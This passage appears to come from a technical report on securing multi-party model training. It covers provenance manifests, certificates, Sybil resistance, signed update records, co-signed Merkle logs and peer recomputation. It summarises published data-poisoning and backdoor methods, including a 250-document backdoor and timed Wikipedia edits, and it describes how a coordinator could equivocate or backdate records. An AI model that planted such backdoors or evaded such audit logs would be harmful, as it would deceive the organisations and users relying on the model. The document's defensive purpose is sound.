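Unlike this advice, the EU's AI Act is binding. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the quality of their training, validation and test data, including how they collected the data and where it came from. Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pre-trained components. Neither article prescribes hashes or signatures. The duties fall mainly on the provider of the finished system, who in a shared run would need records from all twenty organisations.

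These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

### Data poisoned before signing

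If data are already poisoned when someone signs them, the signature is still valid and every later check passes. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using 250 documents, which would be ordinary leaves in an organisation's Merkle tree.

Wikipedia is a more realistic case. Many language data sets use its periodic snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when the snapshot would reach an article, and insert a false edit just beforehand. Editors might soon remove the edit, but the snapshot would keep it permanently. The researchers estimated that such edits could get into 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did nothing to stop them, though they expected bans and editing limits to reduce this. A hash of the snapshot would not reveal the false edits, because it would only confirm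 that everyone had received the same copy.

Allowing time for review before the data is finalised helps here. Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. By their estimate, this would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay. It would not catch subtle changes that look correct to a human reader.

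Recording more information about an item's origin doesn't prove that the item is genuine. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, had each contributor hide in its images a code computed from the time, the place and a secret key. They state that a valid code shows only that someone with the key vouched for that time and place, not that the image is genuine.

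The usual reply is that provenance is useful even if it doesn't detect poison, because it lets the organisations decide before training which sources to accept. The NSA's first recommendation is to use authoritative sources where possible. Accepting only such sources shuts out an attacker who can only buy old domains or post text on obscure websites. It gives much less protection against one who can get poisoned text into a source that many developers trust, such as Wikipedia. It also reduces the amount of training data, which may matter more to a small organisation than a risk it has never seen materialise.

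The stronger part of the reply is that source records help organisations remove poison once someone discovers it. Suppose that in round 300 the organisations learn that a website had been serving manipulated pages. If every manifest records sources, each organisation can list the affected items within minutes and publish a new root without them. Without those records, they would have to search about 20 billion tokens of text for the poison by its content, perhaps without knowing the trigger.

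This works only if the manifest is detailed enough. The leaves in Dahme's tree contain an identifier, a label and file hashes, but no separate field for the source, so finding everything that one annotation vendor had labelled would require another record. A signature over an entire data set identifies the organisation that supplied it, but not the website or employee behind a bad item. Removing items from the manifest does not change the shared model, which has already trained on them for 300 rounds. The organisations would still have to repair the model or return to an earlier version.

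## Admitting contributors and signing their updates

Anyone can create a key pair and make valid signatures with it, so a run needs a rule for whose keys to accept before anyone can rely on its signatures. The twenty organisations can agree on this rule when they sign their contract, because they already know one another. Deciding whose keys to accept is harder in a run open to strangers.

### Members with certificates

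Known members usually identify themselves with certificates. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, from the US standards institute, defines a certificate as data that identify a public key and its owner, signed by a trusted party called a certification authority. NIST adds that binding a key to an identity requires proof that the owner holds the private key. The twenty organisations could proceed like this:

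1. Each organisation generates its own key pair and hands over the public key through a channel the others trust, such as the contract signing.
2. The certification authority sends each organisation a new random number, which the organisation signs to prove that it holds the private key.
3. The authority checks the organisation's legal identity and signs its certificate.
4. All twenty organisations sign the finished list of members and keys.

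If the coordinator also acts as the authority, step 4 prevents it from quietly adding a twenty-first member that it controls. None of the steps reveals whether two members share a parent company, so the contract should require members to disclose common ownership.

### One party posing as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how little an open system can establish without such an authority. In its model, an identity can be the hash of a public key. Nobody else can forge that identity and its owner can keep using it, but one party can own any number of them. In *PQS-BFL*, a study of signed updates, Commey and Crosby (2025) generated a key pair in about 0.15 ms on a desktop computer. At that rate, one party could make a thousand in less than a second.

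Suppose nineteen honest organisations let anyone join by registering a key, and an attacker registers nineteen keys. All the attacker's signatures are valid, and it has half the weight in the average even if each of its updates is of normal size. Comparing each update with what most contributors sent is also unreliable, because half of the updates come from the attacker.

Douceur argues that without an authority, two parties can prove they are distinct only by doing something one of them could not do alone. The system could require newcomers to reply within a short time, store a large block of random data or solve a puzzle. In his puzzle, the newcomer receives a random value y and must find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z together ends in n zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking the answer always takes one hash.

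He then proves four limits on such tests:

- A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest contributor can pose as ρ contributors. If one graphics card is enough to pass, a company with 500 cards can pass 500 times.
- Unless all newcomers take the test at the same time, one party can reuse its hardware and pass as often as it likes.
- If q existing members can vouch for a newcomer, q colluding members can admit any number of false identities. A single attacker with the resources of q + 1 minimal contributors can do the same.
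- If members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can gain one identity for every q honest members. With 60 honest members and three vouchers per newcomer, it gains 20.

These limits hold even though Douceur assumes an unusually favourable network, in which every honest message arrives. He concludes that large open systems cannot realistically meet the conditions for keeping false identities out. Other researchers seem to have had trouble finding a way around this. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* classified 90 papers, and about half either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it.

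Shared training has one advantage over the systems Douceur studied, because every contributor has to do a lot of computing in the same round. A party posing as ten of the twenty contributors would need to run 500 local steps per round instead of 50. The extra computing limits false identities only if someone checks that the updates come from real training, and even then a party with enough hardware can pass as ten.

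Some systems implicitly rely on an authority. A system that allows one contributor per internet address depends on whoever assigns the addresses, and one that accepts keys built into chips depends on the manufacturer. Douceur warns that changing such a mechanism can remove the protection it provides, even when the change seems unrelated to that protection.

### Deposits

An open run can instead require each contributor to lock up a deposit, which the contributor loses if someone proves that it cheated. The deposits stay locked throughout the run, so an attacker needs a separate deposit for each identity, whereas it could use the same computer to solve puzzles for several identities in turn. With a deposit of $10,000, posing as nineteen contributors would tie up $190,000.

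That money comes back if nobody catches the attacker. If an attacker uses k identities with a deposit of D each, and has probability p of losing them all, its expected loss is

p × k × D

With a one in ten chance of being caught, the attacker in the example expects to lose $19,000, plus the cost of tying up the rest. This may deter a free-rider who wants a cheap share of the model, but probably not someone who values a working backdoor at millions. Backdoors are also hard to detect, which makes p small. Raising the deposit would help against poorer attackers but would also exclude honest contributors with little money.

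Deposits make false identities expensive, but they don't show that any two contributors are distinct. They suit training runs with open entry, such as Covenant-72B, better than they suit the twenty organisations, which can penalise cheating through their contract.

### Anonymous credentials

A contributor may want to prove that it is an admitted member without revealing which one. Karakoç, Karaçay and colleagues (2022), in *A Security-Friendly Privacy Solution for Federated Learning*, proposed a way to do this with partially blind signatures, in which the server signs a key without seeing it but adds the round number itself. Each round works as follows:

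1. The contributor creates a new key pair, disguises the public key and sends it to the server.
2. The server signs one disguised key per contributor, together with the round number.
3. The contributor removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a key the server has never seen.
4. After training, the contributor signs its update with the new private key and sends it through a random chain of other contributors, so the server cannot tell where it started.
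5. The server checks that nobody has used the key in this round, verifies its own signature on the key and then verifies the contributor's signature on the update.

The server can inspect each update in full and verify that no member has submitted two. It should mark a key as used only after both signatures pass, because otherwise anyone who had seen the key could use it up with a fake submission.

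This scheme does not replace admission, because the server must already know which parties are entitled to a key. It also removes most of the accountability that the twenty organisations want. The server can reject a poisoned update if it finds one, but the attacker gets a new key for the next round. A contributor can also drop a competitor's update instead of forwarding it. Karakoç and colleagues only partly address this by letting the server continue with a few updates missing. Forwarding 2 GB updates several times would also be slow, and the paper discusses overhead without measuring it.

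### The signed update record

PQS-BFL has each contributor sign only a hash of its model. A signed update record should cover much more. For contributor k in round t, the record could be

recordₖ,ₜ = run ‖ t ‖ H(wₜ) ‖ H(keyₖ ‖ Δₖ) ‖ data rootₖ ‖ H(code) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(previous recordₖ) ‖ keyₖ

Here keyₖ is the key identifier, a hash of the contributor's public key. The contributor signs the whole record. As in the data manifest, the fields need fixed lengths.

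| Field | Attack that can succeed without it |
|---|---|
| Run | Someone reuses an update from another run that began with the same model |
| Round | After the organisations return to an earlier model, someone resubmits an old update made for it |
| Hash of the base model | The coordinator sends one organisation an altered base model, then blames it for the resulting update |
| Hash of the update | Someone replaces the update on its way to the coordinator |
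| Merkle root of the data | An organisation with several versions of its data chooses a clean one to show the auditor afterwards |
| Hash of the code | An organisation changes the training code and later denies that it had agreed to a particular version |
| Hash of the settings | An organisation takes ten local steps and later claims that it never declared fifty |
| Hash of the previous record | The coordinator removes one of the organisation's earlier records without leaving a visible gap |
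| Key identifier | Another contributor signs the same record with its own key and claims the work |

The round number is needed because the organisations may restore an earlier base model, even though the base model normally changes every round. If they discover poison in round 300 and go back to the model from round 200, the next round should be 301 rather than 201, so that old records for the restored model remain invalid.

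The update hash includes the key identifier to stop one contributor from copying another's update. If contributors published H(Δₖ) alone before sending their updates, a copier could put another contributor's hash in its own record and submit the update once it appeared. With the key identifier inside the hash, the copier would need the update itself to compute the correct hash for its own key.

Linking each record to the organisation's previous one reveals deletions. If the coordinator removes an organisation's record for round 212, the record for round 213 still contains the missing record's hash. The link also exposes an organisation that signs two different records for one round and shows them to different parties, because both records have the same predecessor. An organisation's first record has no predecessor, so it can use the hash of the signed membership list instead.

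An organisation can still lie in its record, but its signature ties it to a specific claim that an auditor can test. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator receives only the masked update, so the record would have to contain the masked update's hash. Anonymous credentials conflict with the record more directly, since the data root and the link to the previous record would both identify the sender.

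### Checks at the coordinator

The coordinator should do the cheap checks first and avoid opening a file before it knows who sent it. This order works for the example:

1. Check the lengths of the record, signature and public key. NIST requires software to reject ML-DSA signatures and keys of the wrong length, because skipping this check can weaken the scheme.
2. Look up the key identifier and confirm that the key belongs to a current member and is valid for this round.
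3. Verify the signature on the record.
4. Compare the run, round, base model, code and settings with those announced for the round, and the data root with the organisation's published manifest.
5. Check the link to the organisation's previous record, and confirm that it has not already submitted a different record for this round.
6. Receive the update, hash the bytes as they arrive and compare the result with the record.
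7. Decompress and read the update, checking that every array has the expected shape and contains only finite numbers.
8. Issue a signed receipt and pass the update on for testing.

Running the checks in this order prevents a stranger from making the coordinator download 2 GB by sending a made-up record. If a check fails, the coordinator should log the reason so that the organisation can find out whether the fault was in the network, the file or the key. The coordinator should also issue a receipt for an update that fails step 7, because the organisation did sign those bytes.

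### Turning an update into bytes

An update is a set of tensors, or arrays of numbers, usually several for each layer of the model. Hash functions work on bytes, and software can write the same numbers as bytes in many ways. Two programs may store the layers in different orders, put the bytes of each number in a different order, or add a creation date to the file. Each difference changes the hash even though the update is the same, and the coordinator might mistake this for tampering.

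The organisations should therefore agree on a list of tensor names in a fixed order and each tensor's shape, number format and byte order, and allow no optional metadata. The file format must not allow code to run when a program opens the file, as Python's pickle format does.

Contributors should hash exactly the bytes they send. If the coordinator converts a two-byte number to four bytes for averaging and then converts the result back, rounding may change it. Rounding may also change an update if an auditor adds it to the base model and then subtracts the base model. Checking the hash later therefore requires the original file or a fully specified method for recreating it.

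### Protecting and replacing keys

NIST calls secure key management essential to digital signatures but leaves the details to separate guidance. A private key stored on the training machines is exposed to everyone who can run code there. It is safer in a separate hardware module that signs records on request and never releases it. Malware on the training machines could still use the module to sign a poisoned update, so the module should at least sign only one record per round.

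An ML-DSA private key can be stored as the 32-byte random seed that generated it, and NIST requires the same protection for the seed as for the key. The standard's default signing method adds fresh randomness to each signature. The standard also allows a deterministic version, but NIST advises against using it on devices where an attacker might measure or disturb signing and the operator has no other way to prevent this.

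Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. If the organisations changed keys every 100 rounds, the run would use 100 keys. Each organisation should sign its new key with the old one so that its records stay linked, but the certification authority should confirm the change separately. Otherwise, a thief could use a stolen key to approve their own key and lock out the real owner.

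Signatures made with a stolen key look exactly like the owner's, so the organisation that owns the key should compare the public log with its own records every round. If the thief submits first, the organisation's submission will fail as a duplicate, which is a clear warning. The theft is harder to notice if the thief submits only in rounds the organisation misses.

An organisation that discovers its key has been stolen needs the authority to revoke it with a signed notice stating the first round in which the key is no longer valid. Choosing that round is difficult because everything the thief signed before the notice remains valid unless the revocation is backdated, and allowing backdating means an organisation could disown its own poisoned update by claiming that its key was stolen.

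### Ed25519 or ML-DSA-65

Ed25519 is a widely used signature scheme with short keys and signatures. Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, describe it as safe against ordinary computers but breakable by a sufficiently large quantum computer. The alternative is ML-DSA-65, the quantum-resistant scheme in Dahme's pipeline. ML-DSA-65 is the middle of three security levels in the ML-DSA standard, FIPS 204, which NIST published in August 2024.

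The table shows how much space 10,000 signatures would take and how long each operation took in Commey and Crosby's tests. They did not test Ed25519, so the table includes their results for ECDSA, another elliptic-curve scheme. Falcon and SPHINCS+ are other schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

| Scheme | One signature | 10,000 signatures | Signing | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 0.64 MB | not tested | not tested |
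| ECDSA | 71 bytes | 0.71 MB | 0.16 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 6.7 MB | 3.28 ms | 0.30 ms |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 33 MB | 0.66 ms | 0.54 ms |
| SPHINCS+-SHA2-128s | 7,856 bytes | 79 MB | 132 ms | 3.64 ms |

ML-DSA-65 signatures are about 52 times as long as Ed25519 signatures, but 33 MB of signatures is negligible beside 20 TB of updates. Even if compression reduced each update to 27 MB, the signatures would add about 0.01%. The extra length matters more on a public blockchain, where users pay for storage and computation, or in a run with millions of phones.

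Hashing the update takes far longer than signing the record. At an assumed 500 MB per second on one processor core, hashing 2 GB takes four seconds, about 6,000 times as long as an ML-DSA-65 signature. The coordinator must hash 40 GB per round, which would take 80 seconds on one core or four seconds on twenty. It can hash the updates as they arrive, and receiving 2 GB over a 1-gigabit connection already takes 16 seconds.

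Standard Ed25519 reads the message twice, so signing the whole update would be slower than signing a short record that contains its hash. Signing the record is secure only if nobody can find two updates with the same hash. According to NIST, keeping the full strength of ML-DSA-65 requires a hash of at least 384 bits, so the organisations should use SHA-384 or SHA-512 for the record instead of SHA-256.

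Whether the organisations need quantum-resistant signatures depends on how long they will rely on the keys. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, distinguishes signatures from encryption. An attacker can save encrypted messages today and read them once it has a quantum computer, but a forged signature is useful only while people still trust the key. If an independently preserved log shows that a record existed before such computers did, a later forgery does not make that record false. A forged record with a valid signature could still cause trouble if someone presents it as "forgotten" in a lawsuit years after the run.

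ML-DSA-65 is a sensible choice for the twenty organisations because its overhead is small. They could also sign each record with the older scheme, which adds only 64 bytes, in case someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA-65.

### The overhead in PQS-BFL

Commey and Crosby tested ML-DSA-65 in complete training runs with 3, 10 and 30 contributors. The contributors trained small image and movement classifiers, and a blockchain recorded the signed hashes. With three contributors training a model to recognise handwritten digits, the average round took 8.12 seconds without signatures, 8.14 seconds with ECDSA and 9.01 seconds with ML-DSA-65. Accuracy was about 99% in all three cases.

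The cryptography accounted for very little of the difference. Signing and verifying three updates with ML-DSA-65 took about 3.5 ms, or 0.04% of the round. The blockchain was much slower. Replacing it with a fixed 0.05-second delay reduced the average round to 6.88 seconds.

These results support the claim that signing adds little overhead, but they provide little evidence about how the system would run on a real blockchain. Commey and Crosby simulated the blockchain on one computer and estimated the overhead of verifying ML-DSA-65 signatures on it rather than implementing verification. The abstract gives an average transaction time of about 4.8 seconds, but the times in the detailed results range from 0.03 to 0.37 seconds.

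The results for larger groups look doubtful too. The reported blockchain overhead per contributor falls in exact inverse proportion to the number of contributors, so the total is the same for 3, 10 and 30. The total should grow if everyone submits a separate update, so this may be an averaging error. The experiments also do not show the overhead of hashing a 2 GB update, because the largest model had only about 238,000 parameters.

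The signature in PQS-BFL does not cover the run or round, so the blockchain would have to prevent replays. Commey and Crosby acknowledge that the blockchain may itself use signatures that a quantum computer could break.

### What identification adds to filtering

A system that knows who its contributors are can also exclude a cheater permanently. In *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 simulated contributors, who trained a small network to predict diabetes from survey answers. The attackers first sent large random updates. When the system detected and disconnected them, they rejoined and sent smaller, less conspicuous updates.

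The coordinator used one of two robust aggregation rules, Krum or trimmed mean. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours, while trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. In a second set of runs, contributors also had to prove their identity when they connected, and the system refused anyone it had already disconnected.

| Aggregation rule | Final accuracy without identification | Final accuracy with identification | Difference |
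|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 50.5% | 74.0% | 23.5 points |
| Trimmed mean | 58.1% | 74.6% | 16.5 points |

The aggregation rules did all of the detection, and identification only kept out attackers that a rule had already caught. With trimmed mean, the model's accuracy fluctuated at first because the rule had not yet caught some of the attackers. An attacker that the rule never flags could therefore take part in every round with a valid identity.

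Szeląg and colleagues do not state how many contributors were malicious or how accurate the model would have been without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the damage the combined defence prevented. They also did not test a simple list of banned public keys, which might have worked equally well if attackers could not register new keys.

Szeląg and colleagues propose a scheme that depends on attackers being unable to change identity, which they consider realistic in some cloud systems. But in their implementation, a contributor announces its own identity and the coordinator returns a matching secret key. Unless something else prevents it, a banned attacker could return under a new name, which is the problem Douceur described.

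The coordinator also knows every contributor's secret key, so it could impersonate any of them. Such keys may be acceptable for controlling who connects, but they are useless as evidence in a dispute with the coordinator. The twenty organisations should each generate their own private key and never share it.

Permanent exclusion also makes false alarms more harmful. Trimmed mean discards extreme values even when every contributor is honest, and a children's hospital may send unusual updates because its patients differ from everyone else's. Szeląg and colleagues suggest using reputation over several rounds to avoid disconnecting honest contributors.

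## Keeping a log that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

If the coordinator stores the signed update records in its own database, it can delete records, though it cannot forge them without the organisations' private keys. The link from each record to the organisation's previous one reveals a deletion from the middle of the sequence, but not from the end. The coordinator can also backdate entries that it writes itself. If someone discovers in round 300 that an update from round 212 was poisoned, the coordinator could add a favourable test result dated round 212. It could also show contributors and auditors different versions of the database, both with valid signatures throughout.

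Nobody else can detect this, because only the coordinator knows what the database contained last week. After every round, the other parties need to receive a short value that commits the coordinator to everything recorded so far.

### From a hash chain to a Merkle log

The simplest such value comes from a hash chain. Each new value, called the head, covers the newest record and the previous head:

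headₙ = H( headₙ₋₁ ‖ H(recordₙ) )

Changing record 4,000 changes its head and every later one, so anyone who saved a later head can notice. Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *RollupFL*, describe a chain with one link per round:

chainₜ = H( chainₜ₋₁ ‖ H(recordsₜ) ‖ H(wₜ₊₁) )

Including the next base model, wₜ₊₁, ties the round's updates to the model that came out of them.

To prove that the first of 10,000 records belongs under the final head, the coordinator has to supply the hashes of the other 9,999, about 320 kB. Twenty organisations can easily handle that, but the same proof would take 320 MB in a run with 10 million updates. A Merkle log needs only 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, for a run of that size.

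The best-known Merkle logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that publicly records the certificates identifying websites, so that a site's owner can notice one issued without permission. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies two kinds of proof for such a log. One kind, the inclusion proof, works like those for data manifests and takes at most 14 hashes for 10,000 records, or 448 bytes (672 with the longer SHA-384).

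A consistency proof shows that a newer tree only adds to an older one. Suppose an organisation saved the root when the log had six records, and the log now has seven. Writing H₁₋₄ for the hash that covers records 1 to 4, and so on, the two roots are

old root = H( H₁₋₄ ‖ H₅₋₆ )

new root = H( H₁₋₄ ‖ H( H₅₋₆ ‖ H₇ ) )

The coordinator sends the three hashes H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇. The organisation computes the old root from the first two and compares it with the one it saved, then computes the new root from all three. If the coordinator had altered record 2, no value of H₁₋₄ could satisfy both equations. The proof for a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, for the finished run. Laurie and colleagues also add one byte before records and a different byte before inner hashes when hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an inner hash as a record.

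After each round, the coordinator would add the 20 records and one signed entry of its own. This entry should list the updates the coordinator used and their weights, the updates it rejected and why, and the hash of the next base model. The coordinator would then sign the new root. The extra entries bring the log to 10,500 entries, and each inclusion proof still needs only 14 hashes.

### Log co-signers

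A dishonest coordinator can still keep two Merkle logs, one for the organisation whose update it dropped and one for everyone else. Each log grows correctly, so it passes every consistency proof. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log that shows different views to different readers defeats their audits, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Comparing roots exposes this equivocation, because two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove the fraud to anyone. The twenty organisations could send each other the root they receive each round, but this does not protect a regulator or customer who arrives two years later. A-SIT, Austria's centre for secure information technology, points out that comparison among readers works only if many of them take part.

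Log co-signers, usually called witnesses, do the comparing in advance. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, works like this:

1. The coordinator sends a co-signer its new signed root, the size of the log when that co-signer last signed, and a consistency proof between the two states.
2. The co-signer verifies the coordinator's signature and checks that the old size matches the one it has stored.
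3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the two roots must be identical.
4. It stores the new root and then returns a signature with the current time.

A co-signer needs to store only the latest root of each log. It has to compare a new root with the stored one and replace it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could put an older root back into storage, and the coordinator could then extend that root differently.

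An honest co-signer will therefore never sign two conflicting histories. Suppose there are M co-signers and readers accept a root only if q of them have signed it. Any two groups of q co-signers share at least

2q − M

members, and all of these would have to sign both histories. With five co-signers and a threshold of four, the coordinator would need three accomplices, but the log would stall if two co-signers were offline. Lowering the threshold to three lets the log survive two outages, but a single accomplice is then enough.

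The twenty organisations could co-sign the log themselves. With a threshold of 15, equivocation would require ten of them to collude. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes a similar role for contributors, in which secure aggregation cannot proceed until those chosen as auditors have signed the current state of the server's record. But the organisations' own signatures may not convince outsiders, because all twenty might want to hide a poisoned model from customers. At least some co-signers should therefore come from outside the run.

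Public co-signing services exist but are at an early stage. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 dedicated devices held by trusted custodians, but acknowledges that one team, Google's TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so they should count as one co-signer in the calculation above. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists a co-signer that an independent operator load-tested with 600 requests per second and 50,000 logs, although its production version was still being built in 2026. Capacity is unlikely to be a problem for a run that needs one co-signature per round from each service.

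According to *tlog cosignature*, the companion specification, a co-signature means only that the root belongs to the largest consistent version of the log that the co-signer had seen at the stated time. The co-signer does not vouch for the entries. The coordinator can also mislead an auditor by serving an old root, which still has valid co-signatures. The witness protocol does not solve this problem, but in a training run every round must produce a new root, so an auditor can simply reject one whose co-signatures are older than the current round.

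### Checking that an update was included

A log helps only if people read it. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, compares an unmonitored log to backups that nobody ever restores. After submitting its update for round 212, an organisation would do the following:

1. Keep the coordinator's signed receipt, which promises to log the record by a deadline, such as the release of the next base model.
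2. Fetch the new root and check that enough co-signers have signed it recently.
3. Verify its record's inclusion proof against that root.
4. Verify a consistency proof from the root it saved after round 211.
5. Find its update in the coordinator's entry for the round, with the right weight or a reason for rejection.

Certificate Transparency uses receipts in the same way. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. If the log later cannot produce an inclusion proof, the promise is evidence against the log. Valsorda notes that in newer designs, readers check the inclusion proof instead of relying on the promise.

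A coordinator that wants to exclude an organisation can refuse to issue a receipt. The organisation should then send its record to the other nineteen, or to a second co-signed log, before the deadline. This proves the record existed in time, although the coordinator can still claim it never arrived. Co-signers cannot refute that claim, because they see the log only after the coordinator has decided what to put in it.

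### Recomputing the average

In each round's log entry, the coordinator claims to have combined certain updates, and anyone who has those updates can check the claim. In *AuditFL* (2026), a design for open federated learning with payments on a blockchain, an auditor fetches every included update, checks its format and shape, reruns the aggregation and compares the hash of the result with that of the accepted model.

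The hashes match only if the recomputed model is identical bit for bit. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same twenty updates in a different order can change the last digits and therefore the whole hash. The organisations need to agree on the order of addition, the number format and the point at which the sum is rounded to two bytes. Any deterministic rule for combining updates works, including robust rules that discard some of them.

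Downloading a round's 40 GB over a 1-gigabit connection takes just over five minutes, and all 20 TB would take about 44 hours. If each organisation recomputes 25 different rounds and signs the result, together they cover the whole run and each downloads at most 1 TB. They should assign the rounds at random after training, so that a coordinator with one accomplice cannot arrange for the accomplice to check the falsified round.

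If the updates must stay hidden from the auditor, recomputation is impossible, but the coordinator could supply a cryptographic proof that it applied the declared rule to all the authenticated inputs, as in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026). Even with open updates, a coordinator can choose weak acceptance rules or include updates selectively, as *AuditFL* concedes, but the log lets the organisations see and dispute those choices.

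### What to keep, and for how long

| Material | Size | What the organisations lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records, round entries and co-signed roots | about 40 MB | Evidence of who submitted what, and when |
| Base models | 1 TB | The ability to return to an earlier model or check a round |
| Updates | 20 TB | The ability to recompute the average or examine a suspicious update |

The records are small enough to keep for as long as anyone uses the model. Each organisation should save its own copy, because public logs can close. For example, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that the project would eventually shut down its 2025 log after opening the 2026 one. An organisation can still verify a saved record offline if it has also kept the inclusion proof and co-signed root.

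If only the hashes of the updates survive, an investigator can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recreate a missing update or tell why it is missing. Valsorda warns of this problem with his own log, where losing an original would look the same as refusing to reveal a malicious one. An organisation that sent a poisoned update has a motive to delete it.

With plain averaging, the others could estimate one missing update by subtracting the sum of the nineteen they have from twenty times the change in the model. But this multiplies the model's rounding errors by twenty, so the estimate would not match the recorded hash and could be too rough to reveal a backdoor.

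Each update is safer when at least two parties with different interests hold a copy. In the Covenant run, as Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes, contributors kept their compressed updates in their own online storage and posted the location and a read key on a blockchain. This spreads the storage burden, but the owner of a storage account can usually delete its files, and nobody can tell from the location alone whether the files have changed. The organisations should also log each update's hash and have someone else copy the update before the round closes.

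Keeping every update indefinitely conflicts with privacy, since individual updates can leak training data. The organisations could keep all 20 TB until they have tested the finished model and used it for a while, then keep a random tenth of the rounds, which would take 2 TB. If an attacker renewed its backdoor in 20 different rounds, the sample would contain at least one poisoned update 88% of the time, but it would contain an attack made in a single round only 10% of the time. If the organisations also sample rounds during training to save space, they should decide whether to keep each round only after its updates are in. Otherwise, an attacker could choose a round that it knows will be discarded.

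### A co-signed log or a blockchain

A blockchain is also an append-only log, but many machines maintain it together and agree on each new block of entries. This makes it harder for one party to refuse an entry, though the system is more complex.

| | Co-signed log | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Too few co-signers collude to sign two histories | Honest parties control most of the stake or computing power |
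| Cost | One server and a few signatures per round | A fee for every transaction |
| Delay | Usually seconds | Seconds to minutes, depending on how many later blocks a reader waits for |
| Control of the rules | The organisations, through their contract | The blockchain's developers and validators, and whoever wrote the program that manages the run |
| Refused entries | The contributor needs a second log | The contributor can usually submit the entry itself |

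Chowdhury and colleagues compared a plain log with a blockchain in RollupFL, their audit system. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits for 20 rounds, with 20 of 50 contributors taking part in each. Some contributors reversed the sign of their updates or tried to plant a backdoor. The round times below are for plain averaging, and the other figures are for runs in which 30% of contributors were malicious.

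| Record | Average round | Attackers identified | "Tamper detection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 ms | not measured | not measured |
| Plain log | 50 ms | 65% | 58% |
| Blockchain | 137 ms | 95% | 92% |

These results give little evidence about whether a blockchain is better than a well-designed log. Contributors signed their updates in the blockchain version but not in the plain log, so the test cannot separate the effect of signatures from that of the blockchain. The test also did not include a log with co-signers. The rise in attackers identified is hard to explain, because a signature does not help anyone recognise a malicious update. The paper uses "tamper detection" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of malicious updates that verification detects. If it had measured detection of altered log entries instead, a correct hash check should have caught all of them.

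The timings are also hard to apply elsewhere. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute most of the extra 92 ms to writing to the ledger, but they do not name the blockchain they used, and public blockchains usually take seconds to confirm an entry. Their model was only about 100 kB, and the attackers stayed the same throughout. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for the twenty organisations, though, since receiving a single 2 GB update takes 16 seconds.

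A co-signed log suits the twenty organisations better because they already have a contract and can agree on co-signers. With a private blockchain, they would trust much the same parties and have more software to maintain. A public blockchain makes more sense for an open run that pays strangers and holds their deposits, since the same system can record a contribution and release the payment. The run can save fees by posting one root per round and keeping the records elsewhere.

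A blockchain does not necessarily remove the central party. According to Covenant AI, the validator with the largest stake, or the most trustworthy one, also kept the copies of the model that late or out-of-sync contributors downloaded. When validators became unstable, contributors could lose their place in the run.

### Random checks among peers

Even a complete log cannot show that an update came from the logged data or that it is harmless, so an update from dishonest training can pass all of these checks. In the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, adding a log or blockchain did not make backdoors less successful.

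Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, address the first of these gaps by having contributors recompute each other's gradients. Their protocol has no coordinator and requires every contributor to have all the training data. Each training step works as follows:

1. A public random seed determines which examples each contributor uses, so anyone can repeat its calculation.
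2. Each contributor splits its gradient into parts and broadcasts a signed hash of every part. It then sends each part to the contributor responsible for combining that part.
3. The combining contributors limit the influence of outliers and broadcast hashes of their results before sending them out.
4. All contributors jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control. It selects a few validators and the contributors they will check.
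5. The validators recompute the selected gradients instead of calculating their own for the next step.

If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone recomputes the disputed gradient and compares it with the hash from step 2. They ban the accused if it cheated and otherwise ban the accuser.

The protocol also has to catch a contributor that combines its part incorrectly. The correct result x for gradient parts g₁ to gₙ satisfies

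Σᵢ (gᵢ − x) · min( 1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖ ) = 0

Each part pulls on the result in proportion to its distance from it, but the pull stops growing beyond distance τ. The pulls must sum to zero, and checking this directly would require everyone to download all the gradients. Instead, the shared random number gives a random direction, and each contributor publishes the component of its own pull in that direction. These components must also sum to zero. The combining contributor committed to its result before the direction was known, so it cannot hide an error by placing it at right angles to that direction.

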